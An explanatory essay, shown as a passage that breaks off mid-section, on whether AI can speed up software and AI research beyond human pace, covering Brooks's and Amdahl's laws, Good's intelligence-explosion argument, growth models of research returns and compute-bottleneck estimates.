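# Can AI speed up software development, including its own, beyond the pace of human programmers?

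## How human programmers set the pace of software, and what recursive improvement means

Software is the instructions that computers carry out, and for most of its history people wrote it by hand. A programmer decides what a program should do, writes it in a programming language, runs it, then looks for errors and corrects them. Large systems need hundreds of people doing this for years. Since the early 2020s, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code have taken over a growing part of the work. The first ones suggested a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject. Current systems, called coding agents, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. They now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

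Engineers write the programs that train AI systems, so whatever speeds up programming could also speed up the making of the next AI system, which may then be better at programming. This loop, in which AI helps build better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. How much faster than human programmers it could go depends partly on what has limited their pace, which was mostly things other than typing.

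### Why more programmers did not mean faster software

Frederick Brooks drew on his experience managing the design of OS/360, an operating system IBM built in the 1960s, to write a famous account of why software runs late. Managers measured jobs in man-months, as if ten people could do in one month what one person does in ten. Brooks (1974) argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in picking cotton. Programmers do need to, because they have to agree on how the pieces of a program will fit together.

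If everyone on a team of n people must coordinate with everyone else, the team has n(n−1)/2 pairs. Five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225, so a team ten times as large has more than 120 times as many. Real organisations avoid most of this coordination. Northeastern University's *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a teaching page, lists the usual remedies: subprojects, specialised roles, and managers who carry messages between groups. Splitting the fifty into ten teams of five, with only the team leaders talking across teams, leaves 145 pairs, but questions between teams must then wait for the leaders to relay them.

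Newcomers also need training from the people already doing the work. In Brooks's example, three people have four months to do a 12-man-month job, but the first quarter takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month teaching them. At the end of that month, five capable people have more than seven man-months of work left and one month to do it, and the project finishes as late as if nobody had joined. This is the reasoning behind Brooks's law, which he introduced as an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

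The figures he collected are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. On nine large systems at IBM, programmers who had very few interactions with one another each produced about 10,000 instructions a year, while those who had many produced 1,500. But harder programs also demand more interaction, and Brooks admitted that nobody could tell cause from effect in similar data from Bell Labs.

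His rule of thumb was to schedule a third of the time for planning, half for testing, and only one-sixth for coding.

Twelve years later, Brooks (1986) turned this into a general argument in *No Silver Bullet*, which divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools available at the time, such as clumsy languages, slow machines and overnight waits for results. Essential difficulties come from specifying, designing and testing the software itself, a large structure of interlocking concepts in which no two parts are alike. High-level languages, which let a programmer write one statement in place of several machine instructions, had raised productivity about fivefold by removing accidental difficulty. Brooks doubted that any successor could do as well. He reasoned that eliminating all accidental work would not give a tenfold gain unless that work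 still took up more than nine-tenths of all effort.

Brooks considered artificial intelligence and rejected it. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." The AI he had in mind was mostly expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, and he found it hard to imagine how a machine could turn a description of a problem into a program except in a few tidy cases. Coding agents now do that routinely. His argument has held up better than his forecast because it was conditional: if a tool helps only with expression, it cannot give large gains. The question now is how much of the essential part, deciding what to say, AI can take over. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that Claude can work out a method for solving a loosely specified problem, but that people still choose which problems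 are worth solving and are better at it than Claude.

Some of the essential part lies outside the programming team. Brooks thought clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a few versions. A faster programmer, human or AI, can supply those versions sooner, but the client still has to try them.

### Tools that build tools

Programmers have always improved their own tools, and in one sense software has been recursive for decades. A compiler is a program that translates a high-level language into machine instructions. Its makers often write it in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself.

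Suppose the programmers find a way for the compiler to produce faster programs. They compile the new version with the old compiler, and get one that produces fast programs but is itself still slow, because the old compiler translated it. They then compile the new version with itself, and now it runs faster too. A third pass yields exactly the same program as the second. Two passes give the full benefit of the idea, and the compiler improves no further until somebody has another one.

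Engelbart (1962), working at the Stanford Research Institute, proposed a kind of recursive improvement that included people. He studied how computers could make people better at solving hard problems, and recommended starting with computer programmers. Some of his reasons were practical (a program, unlike most complex designs, can be tested simply by seeing whether it works), but the last was strategic. Researchers who build tools for programmers are programmers themselves, so each success speeds up their next piece of research. He proposed having groups of four to six people work on getting better at whatever programming their own research required. In the full programme he envisaged, one group would be "lifting itself by the bootstraps" and passing its products on to the rest of the world. The Doug Engelbart Institute reports that he considered this strategy his most important achievement,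 ahead of all his laboratory's inventions.

Engelbart thought the spiral could probably continue indefinitely. It did continue, but people limited its speed. Better editors, languages and displays shortened the time between having an idea and trying it out, which made each inventor more productive without increasing the number of inventors. A person still had to have the idea, notice whether it worked and decide what to try next.

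### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good removed that limit on paper. In 1959, in a report quoted under the title *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The version that later writers cite comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has these steps:

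1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

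Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* reprints the passage, including Good's view that such a machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. No such machine did, which counts against his sense of timing but doesn't affect the steps of his argument.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition, so the argument depends on the fourth. Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how long the design will take, and the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designers' ability, each generation takes longer than the one before, and progress continues without an explosion. Good also wrote only about design, but somebody or something has to build the new machine and test whether it works. The mathematical models in the next section are largely attempts to quantify the fourth step.

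The 1959 wording is in one way more useful than the later definition. It requires a machine to be only "good enough" at design rather than superior at everything, which is closer to present-day argument, mostly about AI that is very good at AI research and perhaps mediocre elsewhere. Good (1962) had also suggested why progress might not pause at the human level. He guessed that a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but that one with that of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. He was speculating about brains and costs, and offered no measurements.

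Experts now take the possibility seriously. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey from the previous year in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. This is a fairly weak claim, since it gives no date or probability.

### Three degrees of recursive improvement

Good's machine does everything. Actual systems have arrived by stages, and it helps to separate three degrees.

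In the first, AI assists people. A researcher asks a chatbot for a short piece of code, pastes it in and carries on. This continues the old pattern of people working faster with better tools. AI can also reduce the time spent training newcomers, which worried Brooks. Anthropic has described new data scientists who load an entire codebase into its coding agent to find their way around and become productive quickly.

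In the second degree, AI does most of the work under human direction. People choose the problems, set the standards and judge the results, while agents write the code, run the experiments and hand subtasks to other agents. Anthropic thinks this is the likely near future of its own research, and much of this has already happened in programming.

In the third, called full recursive self-improvement, AI does all the work, including choosing the direction. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that AI had not reached this point and would not inevitably do so. If it does, the company expects the pace to depend on the supply of compute (the computing power available to train and run models and do experiments) and on how quickly the AI finds ways to use it better.

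The borders between the degrees blur in practice. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, does not separate helping researchers from replacing them, because real workflows mix the two. A rough test is what happens when the people go home. At the first degree, the work stops. At the second, it continues until it reaches a decision that only a person is allowed to make, or can make well. At the third, it continues with no noticeable difference.

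### How a modern AI model is made

Which of these degrees a company has reached depends on the kind of work. A language model such as Claude or GPT is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Making one takes a few main stages, and each needs a different mix of code, ideas and compute.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes an enormous body of text, much of it computer code, and predicts each next fragment. A program measures the prediction error, called the pretraining loss, and repeatedly adjusts all the network's numbers slightly to reduce it. At the largest scale, this takes many thousands of chips running for weeks or months. Engineers write the code that prepares the text, spreads the calculation across the chips and recovers when some of them fail. Research ideas at this stage concern the design of the network, the choice of data and the method for adjusting the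 numbers. Once the training run has started, faster programmers can do little to shorten it.

The pretrained model predicts text well but isn't yet a good assistant or agent. In later training it learns from examples of good answers and practises on tasks that a program, a person or another model can grade. A coding task might be to repair a broken program so that it passes a set of tests. These practice environments are software that somebody has to write. One employee of a leading AI company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand of them, far more than he could have made himself. Running the model on the tasks then takes more compute.

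Researchers run experiments before and during both stages. They first test each change on small models, compare the results, and test the changes that worked on somewhat larger ones, so that they don't discover a bad idea in the middle of a training run that occupies a data centre. Each experiment uses all three inputs, because a person or an AI proposes the change, code implements it, and chips run the test. According to Anthropic, most progress comes this way, by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart.

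In deployment, the stage that the public sees, engineers test the finished model and write the software that serves it to users. Each answer the model gives uses some computing power. The important users for the loop are inside the company. Toner and colleagues found that AI companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, so the model produced in one cycle helps with the work of the next.

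The staff who do all this fall roughly into two groups. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments, collect data and look for efficiency gains. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which projects get the chips. The scientists' work depends heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. AI has so far taken over much more of the engineers' work than the scientists'.

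### What happens when only part of the work speeds up

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 50 of them spent coding, and an AI makes the coding 10 times faster. The coding then takes 5 hours and the other work still takes 50, so the project takes 55 hours, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even if the coding took no time, the project would still take 50 hours, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of 2. If coding took up 80 of the 100 hours, the same tenfold gain would cut the project to 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster, and the speedup couldn't exceed a factor of 5.

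This is Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which speed up only the parts of a program that can run side by side. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in programs of his day had to run one after another, and thought that people might cut that share by half but never by two-thirds. He concluded that parallel machines would reach at most five to seven times the speed of a single processor. In general, if the work that took a share p of the original time runs s times as fast, the whole runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast.

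| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project if that share becomes 10 times faster | Ceiling, if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| One-sixth (coding, by Brooks's rule) | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| Half | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| Two-thirds (Brooks's coding and testing) | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

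The top row shows that faster coding alone would have sped up one of Brooks's projects only a little. An agent that also tests its own work could save much more time, since testing took half of his schedule. The bottom rows show why full automation differs from near-full automation. Going from 95% to 99% of the work raises the ceiling on the speedup from 20x to 100x, and at 100% there is no ceiling, so the whole process goes as fast as the AI and its chips can go. Brooks applied the same arithmetic to people in his nine-tenths argument.

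Anthropic says it has already run into the law. Its agents produced more code, but human review of that code did not speed up and became a bottleneck.

The law's arithmetic is sound, but the law is easy to misapply. The share p has to be the share of time before the speedup. In the 50-hour example, coding takes only 5 of the 55 hours that remain after the speedup. Someone who measured its share then would get 9% and wrongly conclude that automating coding could hardly matter. The calculation also assumes a fixed amount of work, but people write more code when it takes less effort, including tools and experiments they wouldn't have bothered with before. This extra code has some value, though probably less per piece than the code that was already worth writing. The slow part of the job can also get faster. If AI learns to review code in addition to writing it, review will stop being the bottleneck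 and another step will limit the pace.

Much of the disagreement about recursive improvement is about these last points. Toner and colleagues identified four scenarios at their workshop. In the first, AI automates an ever larger share of research, the productivity gain grows from 20% to tenfold and then a thousandfold, and no bottleneck holds up progress for long. In the second, automation also goes far, but the research yields too little for the effort and compute put in, and capabilities level off. In the third, which follows Amdahl's law, people keep doing the tasks that resist automation, and those tasks set the pace. In the fourth, the work itself expands, so progress keeps requiring new contributions that AI cannot yet make.

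The workshop participants did not expect data to settle the matter soon. When an AI fails at a task, some people see a lasting bottleneck, while others see poor tooling that somebody will fix within months. When it succeeds, doubters can say the task was unusually easy to specify and grade. Either side might be right about any given task, and people can't distinguish an obstacle they haven't hit yet from one that doesn't exist.

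### Faster coding, faster research, faster growth in capabilities

The evidence bears on three different claims, and people often offer support for one of them as support for another.

The claim that AI makes coding faster means that a person finishes a given programming task in less time with AI than without it. Researchers can test this by timing programmers who use AI and a control group who don't. Counting lines of code is a poorer test, because a team can merge far more code without getting proportionately more done, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own figures.

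Faster research means that an organisation makes more discoveries per month about how to build AI. Besides coding, this requires good ideas, sound judgement of results, and compute for experiments. An agent that writes an experiment in a minute may then wait a week for the chips to run it.

Faster growth in capabilities means that the models themselves improve more per year than they used to. Better research and using more chips both contribute to this.

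A hypothetical example shows how a large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in AI progress. Suppose coding makes up half the work of research and becomes 10 times faster. Research then becomes at most 1.8 times as fast. Suppose also that half of each year's improvement in models comes from research and half from additional chips. If the contribution from chips grows at the same rate as before, capabilities improve 1.4 times as fast, or less if experiments have to wait for compute or the easier discoveries have already been made. The real shares may be quite different, and the result would change completely if AI also took over the rest of the research.

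Faster improvement in AI models does not by itself show that AI is speeding up its own development. A company that doubles its spending on chips may see its models improve faster without any help from AI.

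## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Economists who study research are less sure. Existing knowledge helps people find new knowledge, but people tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones built a small model of research that includes both effects, and most mathematical work on self-improving AI starts from a version of that model.

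### The growth equation

Let S be software efficiency, the amount a company gets out of a given amount of compute. If S doubles, the same result takes half as much compute. Better training methods, network designs and code all raise S, but buying more chips doesn't. Let R be research effort, for instance the number of researchers. The model is then:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

The growth rate is proportional, like an interest rate, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

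The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Researchers sometimes try the same idea at the same time, so λ is usually less than 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by about 52%.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of S lowers its growth rate by 29% if research effort stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

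The returns to research, r, equal λ divided by β. If a company permanently doubles its research effort, progress speeds up at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. By the time progress returns to its old pace, efficiency, S, has doubled r times. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, so doubling effort produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency by that point.

### Letting AI do the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles too. Since R rises in proportion to S, we can put S in its place:

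growth rate of S = c × S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, then r is above 1 and growth speeds up as S rises. If λ is smaller, r is below 1 and growth slows down. When r is 0.8, AI still improves AI, but each round of improvement adds less research effort than the next round needs.

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before if λ = 0.6, and 107% as long if λ = 0.4.

| Doubling of software efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
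|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 11.2 | 12 | 12.9 |
| 3rd | 10.4 | 12 | 13.8 |
| 5th | 9.1 | 12 | 15.8 |
| 11th | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| First ten together | 90 | 120 | 167 |

The two cases look similar for the first few years, so it is hard to tell from early progress which one we are in. The speed also doesn't depend on r alone. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is again 1.2, but the doublings take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months because the difference between the exponents is half as large.

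If the shrinking doubling times in the r = 1.2 column continued forever, they would add up to just under 15 years, and S would have doubled infinitely many times by then. Real software can't do this, because a fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second and any useful task needs some minimum number of them. Software efficiency therefore has a limit. The equation doesn't include this limit, so it must stop being accurate before efficiency gets there. Nobody knows how far away the limit is.

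Some parts of the software have much nearer limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already use the chip at 50% efficiency, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Progress can also speed up and then stall if AI is good at improving just one part of the system, because the other parts then limit overall performance (Amdahl's law). Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary "growth spurts" are likely.

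### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers cannot observe λ and β directly but can estimate the ratio of the two, r, from historical data. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort was growing, the extra effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty. Then r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

The best-known evidence outside AI on whether new ideas are getting harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort rose while progress per researcher fell sharply across a range of industries, products and firms. Sustaining Moore's Law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

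This doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because it doesn't show that r is below 1. Chip density doubled about every two years, or about 20 times over four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives a rough r of nearly 5 for chip density. The chips weren't doing the research, so companies had to find the additional researchers among people, and chip progress didn't run away.

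Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI software. Their argument has three steps:

1. Once AI can do all of AI research, a company can run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress becomes much faster.
2. Whether it then keeps accelerating depends on whether the improvements outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more.
3. In the past, AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so r is probably above 1 and progress would accelerate even without new chips.

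They considered experiments and long training runs as possible obstacles, and thought that researchers could find ways around them.

The third step depends on data, and the data are poor. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r in five areas of software. They had the best data for computer chess, where they studied the program Stockfish and got an r of about 0.83. The other areas were computer vision; reinforcement learning (how little practice an AI needs to learn a task); SAT solvers, which look for ways to make a logical formula true; and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. The table below adds later estimates that Tadepalli collected, including one by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who simulated the loop in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

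| Software | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | | 0.25–3.10 |
| Several areas | Eth and Davidson | | 1–4 |
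| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges aren't strictly comparable because some are 90% intervals and others are 95%, but most include values both above and below 1. Nearly all of this evidence is compatible with either an explosion or a gradual slowdown. The chess result deserves extra weight because of its data, though a chess engine is much narrower than a language model.

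Most estimates measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the compute needed to use the model after training. Tadepalli's own estimate started from the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, which had fallen about 3.2-fold a year. Combining this with three slower estimates of training efficiency gave a 2.5-fold improvement per year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year over a similar period, which puts r just above 1.

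Dividing one growth rate by the other works only if progress is steady. The ratio is too high if software progress slows during the period, and too low if it speeds up. Erdil and colleagues concluded that simple division probably substantially overstates the returns in computer chess. For AI, it may soon understate the returns instead, because progress is no longer steady if AI has begun to accelerate its own research.

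### What counts as research effort

Researchers have tried to measure research effort by counting scientific papers and staff. Papers on language are a poor measure of the effort behind language models, because many of the ideas came from other fields. For example, residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network, came largely from work on computer vision. Staff numbers at AI companies leave out university researchers and include people who do no research. If effort has grown more slowly outside the companies than inside them, leaving out the outside effort overstates the growth of total effort and makes the estimate of r too low.

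A better measure would combine researchers, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, weighting each by how much the company spends on it. Cunningham and colleagues set out this method but couldn't fully apply it, because companies don't publish the spending shares. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An estimate that counts only people leaves out this AI work and gives too high a value of r.

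When Erdil and colleagues studied the productivity of whole economies, they found remarkably weak statistical evidence that the chosen measure of research effort had much influence on productivity. An estimate of r from such data may therefore mean very little, even though it looks precise.

### Disputes over algorithmic progress

Software efficiency is also hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate how much a model should have improved from additional training compute, then attribute the rest of its improvement to better algorithms. Their estimates vary widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate the yearly gain in pretraining efficiency at about threefold. Cunningham and colleagues list two later estimates for the whole process of making a model, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year.

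To see how much this matters, suppose that research effort triples each year, the figure Cunningham and colleagues use. The estimates then give quite different values of r:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r, if research effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
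| 3.5-fold | Whole process | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Whole process | 2.1 |

The first two rows come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. They found that some of the most important innovations save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. One is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Another is a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. Companies that kept scaling up became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while builders of small models gained much less.

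Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of innovation using a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. If an innovation works equally well at every scale, it raises the whole line, and any company gets the same gain in capability at its existing level of compute. If it works better at larger scales, the line gets steeper, and companies with more compute gain more.

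In a software intelligence explosion, algorithms improve while the stock of chips stays fixed. If past gains came mostly from steeper lines, meaning algorithms that benefit more from added compute, then part of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using more chips, and it would slow down when the number of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the available training compute caps the usefulness of a better algorithm. AI researchers could then discover better algorithms and gain nothing from them until they had more compute.

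The evidence for this is fairly strong but mixed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for changes in the slope in their 2024 data and found them negligible. Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's group has shown conclusively that the simple scale-free model is wrong, but they also offer a different interpretation of the result. Companies were buying more and more chips, so their researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suit large scales. AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for other kinds. Past data can't show how many of those exist, because few people were looking for them.

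### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model starts with AI doing all the research. It also assumes that having more researchers can make up for their being less skilled, which Tadepalli finds implausible. If that were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough. As long as the share of work that only people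 can do keeps shrinking quickly, full automation doesn't have to arrive by any particular date.

To estimate this shrinkage, Tadepalli used time horizons, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR measures them on a set of software and research tasks. If tasks in AI research have a similar spread of lengths, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the time horizon doubles. The central estimate for returns on the capability side is then 3.45, well above the 1.07 for efficiency, though the range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. This calculation assumes that length is what makes research tasks hard for AI. Short decisions that require good research taste could take AI much longer to master than their length suggests.

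Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and 49% of them led to an explosion. Tadepalli points out that this isn't a 49% probability, because the ranges are partly a matter of judgement. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model.

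Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop is already strong enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They multiplied r by two other responses: how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much capability rises when software becomes more efficient. The loop is strong enough if the product is above 1. They set r at 1 and measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On these figures, each additional point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15% for the product to reach 1.

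For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers reported that using AI made them four times as productive. Even if AI had given them no benefit in February 2025, their productivity would have risen by 9% per point, so the researchers conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They also expect the effect per point to be rising.

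The 15% threshold is uncertain, however, and better data could move the answer in either direction. If yearly software progress is tenfold rather than threefold, r would be 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which is below the 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high.

### Several feedback loops at once

AI can help to improve other technologies besides software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For instance, better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let AI do more software research. This is the technological feedback loop. In the economic feedback loop, better technology raises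 output, and some of the additional income pays for more research.

Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could do so alone. Suppose that software and chip design each have r = 0.8, as in the first table, so that a doubling in either field lowers its own growth rate by 7%. Suppose also that a doubling in either field raises the other's growth rate by 15%. When both double, the combined effect is that each grows about 7% faster than before. Successive doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, as they did with r = 1.2.

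For larger networks, the model represents all these effects as a table, or matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one field's yearly improvement rises when its own level or another field's level rises by 1%. In the example, each field's effect is 0.9 on itself and 0.2 on the other. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole network once the fields have settled into growing together. Growth is explosive if this number is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

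The economic loop can operate within a single company. As Cunningham and colleagues note, an AI company that earns more from a better model can buy more chips and data for the next one, and this is already happening. In principle, that loop could accelerate progress without any new algorithms, but each cycle takes longer because the company has to sell something and then wait for the hardware.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation with numbers that match recent trends in AI. Full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other fields, led to a singularity within six years. A singularity here means that growth becomes infinite at a finite date, so the real process would have to depart from the simulation before then. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research. Its contribution to the argument is that a little automation in other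 fields can make up for weak returns in software. Tasks that resist automation don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

An earlier essay, Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* (2025), drew on the mathematics that Halperin and Houlden were then preparing. It put the odds of each loop sustaining acceleration by itself at roughly 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, though chip production has to wait for people or machines to build factories.

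## Limits in the models: experiments, computing power and training time

In the basic model from the last section, every gain in software efficiency adds more AI researchers, who speed up progress. Critics of the software intelligence explosion object that these researchers would also need to run experiments. Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a new training method works, so someone has to test it, which requires chips.

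A company with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments has 100 chips per researcher. If a million AI researchers took over the same chips, each would get a tenth of a chip, or one whole chip for 2.4 hours a day. The AIs would also need chips to run on, which would leave even fewer for their experiments.

How companies use their chips suggests that experiments matter a lot. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used new evidence that emerged after two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the stock market. They found that the run that produces the released model takes less than half of research compute, and the rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

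### The CES production function

The growth equation had a single term for research effort, R. To represent a shortage of chips, economists split R into labour, L, and compute, K, and usually combine them with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L, K and R all start at 1, so an R of 3 means three times today's research effort. The labour share, a, measures how strongly R responds to a small increase in labour. With a = 0.55, 1% more labour gives 0.55% more R. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a is also the fraction of research spending that goes on labour.

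The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At σ = 0 the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Economists call inputs complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if above 1. At exactly 1 the formula becomes R = L^a × K^(1−a).

Suppose the labour share is 0.55, and AI increases labour tenfold while compute stays the same. If σ = 1, R rises to 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.55/L + 0.45/K). With L = 10 and K = 1, that gives 1/(0.055 + 0.45), or about 2. Adding more labour shrinks only the first term in the denominator, so R can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

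| Elasticity σ | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.83 | 3.1 | 14 | 54 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 45 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 318 | none |

With ten times the labour, the middle rows are close together. With a thousand times, they are far apart, so a company could enjoy a good early speedup and still know little about where it will stop. (The function has other uses too: METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* applies it to a jump in the amount of code.)

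Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the old condition holds and the returns to research, r, need only exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the labour share has to exceed 1, so a labour share of 0.55 requires an r above 1.8. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. A labour share of one-third would require an r above 3, which is higher than any of the central estimates in the last section.

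If σ is below 1, R cannot rise above its ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### Estimating the elasticity from company data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. According to the CES formula, a company that minimises its costs uses about σ% more compute per worker when the relative price of compute falls by 1%. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and estimated compute to see how compute per worker had changed with relative prices.

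The first version counts raw compute and gives σ = 2.58. As compute got cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending, which is how buyers behave when one input can replace another.

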